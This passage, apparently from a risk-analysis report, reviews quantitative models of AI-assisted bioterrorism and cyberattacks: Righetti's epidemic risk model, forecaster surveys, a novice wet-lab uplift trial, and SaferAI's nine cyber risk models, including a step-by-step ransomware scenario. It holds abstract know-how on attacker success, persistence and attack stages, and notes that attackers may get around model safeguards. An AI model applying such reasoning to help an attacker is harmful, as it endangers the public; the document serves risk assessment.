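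Specialists disagree far more about laboratory success. Some told Righetti that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to reproduce a virus outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could learn to do it online. In an earlier assessment, twelve experts put the chance of success at 0 to 5% for novices and 55 to 75% for highly skilled people. A larger forecasting survey implied about 1% for STEM graduates and 11% for people with doctorates. Righetti settled on 1% and 20% for the same two groups.

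Both figures are averages over people who would give up at different times. Righetti looked at how long past attackers had spent on their plots, and asked forecasters how long a lone attacker would keep trying to build a virus. He concluded that roughly half of those still trying give up each time the length of the effort doubles. Of the people who put in one month, about 32% would last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year. In the survey, the median forecast of a graduate's chance of success was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Nearly two-thirds of the expected successes therefore come from the 8% who would keep trying for a year or more.

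This is a problem for the AI scenario, which applies the trial's ten-point rise to everyone who attempts an attack. Participants in such a trial would all have three months, but under Righetti's assumption, about two-thirds of attackers would have stopped by then. The 11% estimate is therefore too high unless AI helped the most persistent attackers by much more than ten points or kept people from giving up.

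### Getting it to work outside a laboratory

Operational success covers everything that a laboratory trial leaves out, such as obtaining equipment and materials and not getting caught. Righetti had no direct data, so he collected comparisons. Four difficult steps with a 30% failure rate each would give a success rate of 24%. In a database of plots with unconventional weapons, 10 of the 48 individuals who sought biological agents obtained them, or 21%. For a lower bound, he used 32 plots against American presidents, 2 of which injured the target. For an upper bound, he used 23 elaborate heists, 18 of which succeeded.

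These comparisons describe attackers in general, but the formula requires the chance for people who have already succeeded in the laboratory. Such people are probably more capable or persistent than most, so Righetti adjusted the figure upwards. This is the right way to handle correlated factors, as in the earlier example of the group that may have recruited a chemist. However, the size of the adjustment is a judgement. The study's text also gives a figure of 50% for STEM graduates, which matches neither of its tables.

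Righetti keeps the rate of operational success the same in the AI scenario, even though one of the two thresholds is about planning. He reasons that the AI model would make planning easier but that the newcomers would be less able than the people who can succeed without it, and he assumes that these effects roughly cancel. Meeting the planning threshold therefore only keeps the rate from falling.

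### How often people would try

Righetti had no record of such attempts to count, so he used reference classes, which are sets of better-documented events that may resemble these attempts. He expressed the rate for each class as attempts per million people per year.

| Basis for the estimate | Attempts per million people per year | How Righetti uses it |
|---|---|---|
| People with beliefs that could motivate such an attack, times the share who act violently on extreme beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Lower bound |
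| Past plots with unconventional weapons | 0.01 for STEM graduates | Estimate |
| Attempts to assassinate US presidents | 0.1 | Estimate |
| Forecasting survey | 0.01 to 100 for STEM graduates, 1 to 100 for biology doctorates | Upper bound |
| **Values chosen** | **0.03 for STEM graduates, 0.3 for biology doctorates** | |

The highest figure is five million times the lowest. The estimate from past plots is based on about two people with STEM degrees. The researcher who compiled the cases judged that they might have switched to an epidemic virus. Righetti divides these two cases by roughly 200 million person-years (a person-year is one person observed for one year). Even if both judgements are right, two cases are so few that the true rate could easily lie anywhere between about 0.001 and 0.04 per million person-years.

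Righetti bases one estimate of the rate of epidemic attacks on an analogy with assassinations, which have had 32 publicly listed attempts in some 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million person-years. He thinks epidemic attacks are probably more than ten times rarer than that, but he also suspects that databases miss a large share of the attempts, and he uses the assassination rate unchanged. For STEM graduates he chose 0.03, which lies between this estimate and the one from past plots, with a 90% interval of 0.003 to 0.3.

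The top of the survey's range is too high to fit both the rest of the model and the historical record. On the values above, about 66,000 STEM graduates could already carry out the attack. If 100 per million of them tried each year, they would cause more than one epidemic a year, but no terrorist has ever caused one. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question. A rate of 1 per million, still 33 times his own value, is quite compatible with the absence of any such epidemic so far, because graduates would then cause one about every 76 years.

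The true rate of incidents could be much higher than the publicly recorded rate. The United States has had about eight publicly known incidents with one particular toxin this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Rates also change over time. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and heavy media coverage could cause a similar rise in interest in epidemics. The COVID-19 pandemic does not seem to have had that effect on al-Qaeda or ISIL, though people acting alone may respond differently.

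Righetti assumes that people with biology doctorates attempt attacks at ten times the rate of STEM graduates. They are more aware of the option, and they may be more willing to try because they are more likely to succeed. He points to Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters, but one case is weak evidence for a factor of ten. If both groups had the same attempt rate, the model's estimate of present risk would fall by more than half, but its estimate for the AI scenario would fall by only about a sixth, because most of that risk comes from people without doctorates. AI would then appear to increase the risk by a much larger factor.

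### From a release to an epidemic

Righetti estimates a 40% chance that at least one known virus design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80% chance that it then spreads despite countermeasures. The product is 16%, which he rounds to 20%. He relies heavily on private conversations with specialists and withholds much of his reasoning because it could help an attacker. Withholding it is sensible, but outsiders can't check the 20% figure, and the final risk estimate is directly proportional to it. In the forecasting survey, answers about whether a suitable design exists fell into two opposing clusters, so he gave them little weight.

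To estimate deaths, he could use records of natural epidemics. Most of the sources he compared imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Much of that average comes from a small chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100 million people. Without such epidemics, the average drops to between 0.4 and 1.1 million. His own estimate is 2.5 million, with an interval of 0.1 to 10 million.

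### The headline result and a recalculation

Righetti combined the factors in a Monte Carlo simulation with 100,000 runs. He also asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for their own estimates. The table gives the medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | Present risk | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
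| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

Righetti values the additional 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion. If AI also helped people find more dangerous viruses, his estimate would rise to around 50,000 deaths, mainly because he then assumes 10 million deaths per epidemic instead of 2.5 million. The abstract on GovAI's website gives lower figures for the main scenario, with a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year and about 10,000 expected deaths.

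The death figures are medians across the simulations, but risk in the product formula is an average, which is much higher than the median when a few simulations produce enormous death tolls. If the results are roughly lognormal, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve, intervals this wide imply averages about four times the medians, or around 8,000 deaths a year at present and 58,000 in the AI scenario. A developer comparing expected harm with the cost of safeguards should use the averages.

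The increase in Righetti's AI scenario comes partly from AI making people more able and partly from the assumption that more of them will try. He doubles the attempt rate for everyone without a biology doctorate, on the grounds that more people might try if they knew that AI had greatly improved their chances. The results below estimate how much each part contributes by multiplying the central values in his summary table. Righetti does not report these results, and they differ a little from his own because he simulated whole ranges.

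| | Biology doctorates | STEM graduates | Others | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.12% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.17% |
| AI scenario | 0.24% | 0.87% | 0.26% | 1.4% |
| AI scenario, attempt rates unchanged | 0.24% | 0.44% | 0.13% | 0.8% |
| Present abilities, attempt rates doubled | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.03% | 0.23% |

With attempt rates unchanged, the yearly chance rises from 0.17% to 0.8% instead of 1.4%, so the assumption that they rise accounts for nearly half of the increase. Doubling the attempt rates without changing ability would add only about 0.05 percentage points. The assumption has a larger effect in the AI scenario because it applies to about ten times as many people. Using the body's 26% for operational success gives 0.16% at present, 1.1% in the AI scenario and 0.7% with attempt rates unchanged, so the choice of table hardly affects the conclusion.

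Righetti recognises that the factors reinforce each other. In his simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises, to 1 per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

But he offers no data to support a doubling rather than some other increase. If attempt rates among people without biology doctorates rose fivefold, the yearly chance would be 3.1%. He also applies the reasoning unevenly, since he assumes the AI model doubles the chance of success for people with biology doctorates but leaves their attempt rate unchanged.

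In the AI scenario, the share of the risk from people with biology doctorates falls from about 70% at present to 18%, while STEM graduates account for 63% and everyone else for 19%. The trial that defines the scenario would test only STEM graduates, so the tenfold improvement for people without a STEM degree is an extrapolation.

### What the reviewers add

The reviewers' medians may support Righetti's estimates less strongly than they appear to, because the reviewers had read a draft containing his estimates and reasons, and he advised them to spend about five hours on the task. Some of the agreement may come from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Individual answers varied widely, and in several cases two reviewers' 90% intervals for the same factor didn't overlap.

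The six experts, who included the terrorism researcher Gary Ackerman, expected AI to make less difference than Righetti did. Their median estimate of the number of able people rose from 75,000 to 350,000, compared with a rise from 89,000 to 981,000 in his simulations. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, while his rose sevenfold. They largely agreed with him about the present risk, but their estimates diverged from his when he asked them to imagine a more capable AI model.

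### A survey of experts and forecasters

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) is the larger survey that Righetti drew on for several of his factors. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the yearly risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They answered without seeing Righetti's estimates.

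The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% assuming that large language models (LLMs) had gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. When the question also assumed safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, the experts' forecasts fell back to near 0.3%.

These figures resemble Righetti's, but they cover any human-caused epidemic, which could start with a laboratory accident, a state programme or a large terrorist group. The survey also asked about at least 100,000 deaths, while Righetti asks about 10,000. An answer of 0.3% combines every factor in one number, so it doesn't show whether the expert thinks the risk is low because few people are able to cause an epidemic or because few want to. The survey can't independently confirm Righetti's model, because it supplied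 some of the evidence for his inputs.

The respondents did badly on the only part of the survey that others could soon check. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a summary of the results, reports that experts and forecasters did not expect the capabilities in question before 2030. Research with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, indicated that AI models already had some of them. Taken literally, the experts' conditional forecasts then implied that the risk was well above 0.3%. It is just as possible that the capabilities mattered less than the experts had assumed, because a model can do well on a written test without helping a novice much in a laboratory.

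### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory working on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Righetti was one of the trial's senior authors.

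The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Other results favoured the AI group. It had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. In growing and maintaining cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. A model pooling all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.6. The researchers chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure they registered in advance.

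The trial was too small to determine whether AI improved success rates. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. It is more informative about large effects. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups, calculated from the counts, runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 7 in favour of the AI group. Righetti's laboratory threshold, a rise of 10 points, is above the top of that interval. The tasks, the time allowed and the participants differ from those in his definition, but the result suggests that the models of mid-2025 had not reached the threshold.

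Righetti's model uses the trial only to estimate laboratory success. The trial shows little about operational success because the researchers supplied the equipment and materials. It shows nothing about how long an attacker would persist because the researchers paid participants to attend, and 84% of them came to at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Even for laboratory success, it gives only a relative figure, because participants did the tasks separately and in simplified form and never had to combine them into one project.

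One can still put that relative figure into the risk model. For the three core tasks together, the pooled analysis estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.3, with an upper limit of 2.35. Applying 1.3 to everyone without a biology doctorate, with attempt rates unchanged, raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.17% to 0.19%. Applying the upper limit raises it to 0.24%. These percentages are again calculated here rather than taken from a published result, and they leave out any help AI gave trained biologists, whom the trial didn't study.

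### How forecasters responded to the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median prediction was that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%. Because the groups were small, the ranking might not hold in another survey. But nearly everyone in the field relies on specialists to judge what a capability means in practice, and here the virologists, who had the most relevant expertise, overestimated both what novices could do and how much AI would help them.

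Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat with newer models in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median forecast for the outbreak would then be 0.7%, about twice what it would be if the repeat found no such effect.

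Righetti's model gives a similar result. Increasing STEM graduates' laboratory success rate from 1% to 5%, while changing nothing else, raises the yearly chance from 0.17% to 0.33%. The risk less than doubles because people with biology doctorates currently account for most of it, and the change doesn't affect them. The forecasters may have had other reasons for their answer, such as the share of outbreaks that begin with accidents, in which novices play little part. Still, both results suggest that a fivefold improvement in novices' skill need not mean five times the risk.

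### From mid-2025 models to later ones

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Participants got GPT-5 only in the last weeks and did most of their work with earlier models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. The comparison between the groups is therefore weak evidence of what a current model would add. The results for the internet group will stay relevant longer because they measure how often novices succeed without AI.

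Better models could remove some of the obstacles seen in the trial. AI helped least with assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong answers about sequences and materials. These errors should become rarer as models improve, and Hong and colleagues mention newer systems specialised in biology that already make fewer of them.

Other obstacles had more to do with the users. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. People who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells, so more use of the same models might not have helped. Practice, better training or an assistant that watches through a camera could help, even without a more knowledgeable model.

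For these reasons, Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The forecasters expected slow progress, predicting that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. But forecasters in these surveys have overestimated AI's performance in the laboratory and underestimated it on written tests. Only a repeat of the trial with current models could show whether the gap between laboratory and written-test performance has narrowed.

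## Estimating the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are far more common than biological attacks, so analysts can begin with records of real attempts and losses. But the records have large gaps. Victims can report only the attacks they notice, and many stay silent to protect their reputation. Criminals say little about how many attacks they launch or how often they fail.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which the research organisation SaferAI published in December 2025, uses such records to build nine risk models. Each covers one kind of attack and estimates the expected loss in dollars:

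Expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × loss per successful attack

The first two factors together give threat as a yearly rate. The third is vulnerability and the fourth is consequence.

SaferAI chose the nine scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. It kept combinations that were realistic, distinct and common in the past, and in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Because of this last criterion, the nine models can't show how much AI raises cybercrime on average.

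### A ransomware attack, step by step

In one model, a group of about ten professionals with a budget of around $1 million attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees. The group breaks in through a flaw in a web application, copies the company's data and encrypts the originals. It then demands a ransom, averaging about $100,000, to unlock the files and not publish the copies.

The team divided the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as initial access (getting into the network) and lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others). The model includes a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. Experts estimate the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one, and the model multiplies these chances.

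The model treats every step as a complete success or failure, so it can't represent cases where an intruder gets in but leaves traces that help the defenders later.

The team next set a baseline for attackers who get no real benefit from AI. It used figures from government agencies, security companies and the press, mostly from the previous two or three years. An outside expert reviewed each model. Some attackers were already using AI in those years, so the baseline may include a small effect from AI.

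To estimate what AI adds, SaferAI linked each factor to one of two benchmarks. Cybench consists of security puzzles ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Experts imagined an AI that could solve a given task and all easier ones, then estimated the factor for attackers who used it. Repeating the question for harder tasks shows how the risk grows with the benchmark score.

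The table shows the calculation with invented numbers.

| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Chance of success | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Loss per successful attack | $500,000 | $550,000 | 1.1 |
| Expected loss per year | $80 million | $317 million | 4.0 |

SaferAI defines efficacy uplift as the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it, which is 2.0 here. Volume uplift is the same ratio for the total number of attempts, or 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8. Target uplift, the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims, has no formula. SaferAI looked for it by comparing models of the same attack on small and large targets.

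In the real models, each factor is a range rather than a single number. A computer draws values from the ranges many times, as in Righetti's simulation of biological attacks, and each draw uses the same expert's estimates for all the factors. An expert who expects AI to have a large effect on one factor tends to expect a large effect on the others, so averaging each factor separately would repeat the mistake in the earlier example of the chemist.

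### What the human experts disagreed about

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate AI's effect on the ransomware model, and nine accepted. The model had ten factors and the study used five tasks from each benchmark, so a full set came to 50 estimates. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They first worked alone, discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then estimated everything again.

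They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the loss per attack, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. The disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder.

The nine experts tended to give wider ranges when their answers were further from the group average. The correlation between range width and distance from the average was 0.38 on average, but it varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. Some experts were therefore about as confident in their unusual answers as in their ordinary ones. One expert gave a figure a third of the baseline value, which suggests he had overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task linked to a factor.

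Their reasoning about the number of groups had little to do with benchmarks. Some argued that the main obstacle to joining the ransomware business isn't technical. For example, LockBit, a gang that supplied its software to partners, had asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin, which AI wouldn't help them obtain. Others thought newcomers could work alone using old ransomware code that anyone can download, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. Sceptics replied that an unknown group would struggle to make its threats credible. Another possibility was that existing groups would turn to smaller companies, in which case this model would count them as additional attackers even though the number of criminals hadn't changed.

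Several experts expected AI to save a great deal of time on finding flaws and writing code to exploit them, which could let each group attempt more attacks. The counterargument was that a group might not want to launch many more attacks if that would attract attention. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

### Language models in the role of experts

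The nine risk models require thousands of estimates, far more than the volunteers could supply, so SaferAI used Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for eight of them. SaferAI instructed Claude to answer as five different security specialists, and one human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

Experts and a language model both estimated the probabilities and quantities in the ransomware model. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Because the quantities are multiplied together, these differences compound. If one estimator's figures for the number of groups, the attempts per group and the loss per attack are each half of another's, the resulting total is an eighth as large. In some cases, the experts' estimate of the increase in risk was more than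 ten times the language model's.

The simulated specialists also agreed with each other more than the real ones did. Their agreement is weak evidence that they were right, because all five were the same language model with different instructions. They sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though, according to the instructions, it could also solve the easier ones.

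SaferAI suspects that the language model's totals are too low, but the human totals could be too high. The average of the human totals lies above the middle half of their distribution because a few very high values pull it up. Nobody has compared either set of totals with later attacks. The close match on probabilities shows that the language model can reproduce specialists' judgements about technical steps. Specialists disagree most about the number of attackers, so there is much less of a common view to reproduce.

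### Results from the nine models

The table shows whether the models predicted a rise with the best AI of October 2025. The first column groups attackers by SaferAI's estimate of their resources.

| Attacker | Attack | Total risk | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing and altered invoices | Higher | Higher |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft using bought passwords | Higher | Not higher |
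| One to three people with about $10,000 | Stealing passwords for resale | Higher | Higher |
| About ten professionals with $1 million | Flooding a website with traffic | Higher | Higher |
| About ten professionals with $1 million | Ransomware, small company | Higher | Higher |
| About ten professionals with $1 million | Ransomware, large company | Lower | Higher |
| Leading cyber-capable institution | Sabotage of a regional power company | Higher | Higher |
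| Leading cyber-capable institution | Sabotage of a multi-state power company | Higher | Higher |
| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage against an arms manufacturer | Lower | Not higher |

Amateur phishing had the largest increase. The language model's explanation was that AI already writes personalised emails and gathers information about victims. This is plausible, but neither benchmark tests those skills, so the size of the increase reflects the language model's general assumptions about AI more than the benchmark scores.

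The two decreases are hard to believe. The language model reasoned that current AI tools would slow down or mislead a skilled attacker, but a skilled attacker who finds a tool unhelpful can stop using it. SaferAI points to a second cause, which is statistical. For quantities, the average of a range is

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline loss per attack is most likely $2 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $15 million. The average is $4 million. If the language model then raises the most likely value to $2.5 million, but with a narrower range of $1.5 million to $3.5 million, the average falls to $2.5 million. The estimated risk drops by more than a third even though the most likely value has risen by a quarter. The same fault may have lowered the estimates in the other risk models without turning an increase into a decrease.

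The team compared the logarithms of the multipliers to find out which factors mattered most, because logarithms can be added to get each factor's share of the total increase. In the invented ransomware example, the doubled chance of success accounts for half of the increase and the extra attempts per group for 29%. Across the nine real models, no factor was consistently the most important. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor, and the reasons in the language model's output included the risk of detection by the police and a lack of infrastructure. Among the technical steps, AI helped most with initial access, running malicious code, and the final damage, such as encrypting files.

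Ransomware showed little sign of target uplift. The number of groups attacking small companies rose, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. For power companies, the number of attackers rose more for large targets, but the number of successful attacks rose more for small ones.

SaferAI advises against using the exact figures for decisions and offers them as a starting point for criticism. The directions and comparisons are somewhat more reliable than the dollar amounts, but in eight of the nine scenarios they also depend on a single language model.

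### Benchmark scores that have moved on

The results above describe the AI of October 2025. At that time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 Cybench tasks that Anthropic tested it on. On BountyBench, OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model found 12.5% of the flaws unaided.

Turning such scores into model inputs takes some rough approximations. The five BountyBench flaws that Codex found ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, with 1st being the easiest. SaferAI added these ranks to get 113. It then summed the ranks from the easiest flaw upward and stopped at the 14th, because 1 + 2 + … + 14 is 105 and adding 15 would exceed 113. SaferAI therefore modeled Codex as able to find the 14 easiest flaws, although Codex had found only two of those and three much harder ones.

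The human study had used fewer tasks, so SaferAI used the nearest one available for the human version. The paper's text ranks that task 13th, but its table ranks it 16th. If 16th is right, the rule required a much easier task, ranked 3rd, and the human estimate for 2025 AI is too high. The two versions also assumed different levels of AI ability on Cybench, the 11th task for the humans and the 19th for the language model, so on that benchmark the humans predicted more harm than the language model did, but from a weaker AI.

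Stronger models have come out since, so the estimates for "state of the art" AI are out of date. SaferAI also estimated the risk from AI that can solve the hardest tasks SaferAI selected, a level it calls saturation, and the total risk was again much higher. In the risk model for a large power company, for example, the language model estimated that the AI of 2025 could not meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits, but that AI at saturation probably could. For AI released since October 2025, the appropriate estimate is higher than the one for "state of the art" AI, and for the strongest models it may be close to the one for saturation.

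By SaferAI's simplest conversion, an AI reaches saturation on Cybench once it solves about 90% of the tasks. On BountyBench, where SaferAI adds up the ranks of the solved tasks, it must solve all 47. A risk estimate for a new AI could therefore depend heavily on which benchmark its developer reports. Beyond saturation, the risk models can't reflect further improvement, so keeping them useful would require harder tests and a new round of expert estimates.

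The models also assume that every attacker has unrestricted use of the AI, either by getting around its safeguards or by using a model that anyone can download and modify. If AI multiplies the risk from each group by four but only half of the groups can use it, the total risk becomes 2.5 times as high, not four times. SaferAI did not adjust for limited access because determined users could still defeat the safeguards on leading models. It also left out improvements in defence because it thought attackers would probably adopt AI faster than defenders.

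### What a network can add

A richer version of the same kind of model could include defences. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is a variable with several possible states and each arrow shows that one variable influences another. Every node has a table giving the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. SaferAI also draws its models as Bayesian networks, but simplifies them so much that they can do little more than multiply factors.

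*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley, proposes fuller networks. It recommends that AI developers set risk thresholds in terms of probabilities of harm, and sketches an example network for phishing. The variables include how well the AI writes, how well email filters work, and how quickly defenders adapt, and the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

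In an example with invented numbers, half of all phishing emails are well written and half are poorly written. The filter misses 80% of the well-written ones, and employees open 50% of those that get through. It misses 20% of the poorly written ones, and employees open 10% of those that get through.

| | Well written | Poor | All emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets past the filter | 80% | 20% | 50% |
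| Opened, if it gets past | 50% | 10% | 42% |
| Gets past and opened | 40% | 2% | 21% |

Carefully multiplying separate factors gives the same total, since 50% × 42% is 21%. But the analyst can also use the network in reverse. If an employee has opened a phishing email, the probability that it was well written is 0.20/0.21, or about 95%. The analyst can also change one variable, such as the share of well-written emails, and the network recalculates everything that depends on it. With separate factors, she would have to remember that better writing affects both the filter and the employee.

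Including defenders can greatly change a risk estimate. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in automated, AI-written emails, compared with 12% for traditional ones. In the same study, a language model identified 97.25% of phishing emails without any false alarms. If a company's filter did as well, and the emails it missed were as persuasive as the rest, only about 1.5% of the AI-written emails would lead to a click. Few companies are likely to have such a filter, and attackers would try to get around it, but for a company that has one, an estimate based on the 54% alone would be far too high.

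The drawback of this method is that it requires many judgements. Suppose a variable has four possible states and depends on three others with three states each. Those three can combine in 27 ways, and each combination needs three probabilities (the fourth follows because all four sum to one). This one box in the diagram therefore needs 81 numbers, where a product formula might use one. Experts would have to provide most of them, including many for combinations that nobody has observed.

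Analysts can systematically replace opinion with data in a network by treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of imaginary cases. If an analyst counts an estimate of 30% as 20 cases, it stands for six successes. Ten real cases with six successes would then bring the estimate to 12 out of 30, or 40%. The number of imaginary cases is also a judgement, and it determines how quickly new data can shift the estimate.

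Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there may not be enough data to build a complex network, and that there are no objective data yet for checking one against intolerable risks. They suggest other tests, such as whether the network covers all the important variables and whether it would have predicted new incidents from earlier information. Their own phishing network has passed none of these tests, because it has a structure but no probabilities estimated from evidence.

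The arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop. To model attackers and defenders responding to each other, an analyst has to draw separate copies of the variables for each period, which again multiplies the number of judgements needed. The method handles correlated factors well, but including the feedbacks that worried the National Academies takes a lot of work.

### Where AI lowers the attacker's costs

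Some of the help AI gives attackers may not change their chance of success. If a group already writes working malware nearly every time, an AI that does it in a day instead of a month makes the attack cheaper but has almost no effect on the probability that this step succeeds.

In their 2025 paper, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind focus on the resources an attack requires. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes their procedure. They selected representative attacks, drawing on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI, and divided them into stages. Experts identified the bottlenecks, which are steps that each take at least 10% of the attack's total resources. The researchers then measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for those steps.

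Suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $30,000 for writing malware and $5,000 for registering websites. An AI that halves the cost of the malware saves 15% of the total, while one that makes the websites free saves only 5%, even if it does very well on a test of that skill. Developers deciding what to evaluate can therefore use the method to focus on tests of the expensive steps.

SaferAI prefers probabilities, arguing that they can also reveal bottlenecks and may suit more kinds of risk. But for cybercrime, cost seems at least as informative. A group with a fixed budget could carry out about 18% more attacks after a 15% saving, even if each attack were no more likely to succeed. A lower cost can also make an unprofitable attack profitable. If an attack has a 5% chance of earning $1.8 million, its expected income is $90,000, so it loses money at a cost of $100,000 but makes money at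 $85,000. The framework measures the saving but doesn't calculate how many people would attack because of it.

### Where the number of attackers comes from

None of these methods derives the number of attackers from what attackers want. SaferAI takes the baseline from records and reviewers, and the change due to AI from experts or the language model. Jackson and colleagues include a node for the type of attacker, but they would take its probabilities from data and expert opinion. Adversarial risk analysis derived the number of attempts for the Spanish company and its rival, but with a single attacker whose motives the analysts assumed.

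SaferAI assumes that an attacker's intent follows from the type of attacker and the method, so intent is fixed within each scenario. Its report notes that a higher chance of success might attract more attackers. But the experts estimate the number of groups and the chance of success separately, so in the calculation, changing the chance of success doesn't change the number of groups. The National Academies found the same fault in the 2006 bioterrorism assessment.

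The ransomware experts reasoned about attackers' choices when they discussed deposits, reputations and police attention. But the model used only their final numbers, as was the case with the intelligence analysts behind the 2006 assessment.

The separation also makes it harder to add the nine models' estimates together. Experts suggested that existing gangs might turn to smaller companies, which would leave those gangs less time to attack large ones. An analyst who counts the new attacks on small companies also needs to subtract the attacks those gangs no longer make elsewhere, and none of the nine models includes a factor for this.

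## How AI changes the choice between routes

Uplift on one route can increase harm in three ways. People who would have taken that route anyway succeed more often. People who would have attacked in some other way switch to it (substitution). And some people who would not have attacked at all now do (what economists would call entry). A single adjustment to the attempt rate, such as the doubling in the GovAI model of bioterrorism, combines substitution and entry. But substitution, unlike entry, also reduces attacks by other routes, such as bombing.

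### The three routes with AI

The group in the earlier example was choosing between a biological attack, a cyberattack and a bombing. If AI raises its chance of success with a biological attack from 1% to 5%, and the group knows this, the expected utility of that attack rises from −9 to −5, still far below the 13 for a bombing. A group that always takes its best option would keep bombing until its chance of success with a biological attack reached 23%, and would then switch completely.

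Under the logit rule with λ = 0.2, the biological share rises from 1.1% to 2.4%. Attempts more than double and each is five times as likely to succeed, so the number of successful biological attacks rises about elevenfold, not fivefold. For an option that attackers rarely choose, a good approximation is

increase in successful attacks ≈ (new chance / old chance) × exp(λ × value of success × change in chance)

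which here is 5 × exp(0.2 × 100 × 0.04), or 5 × 2.2.

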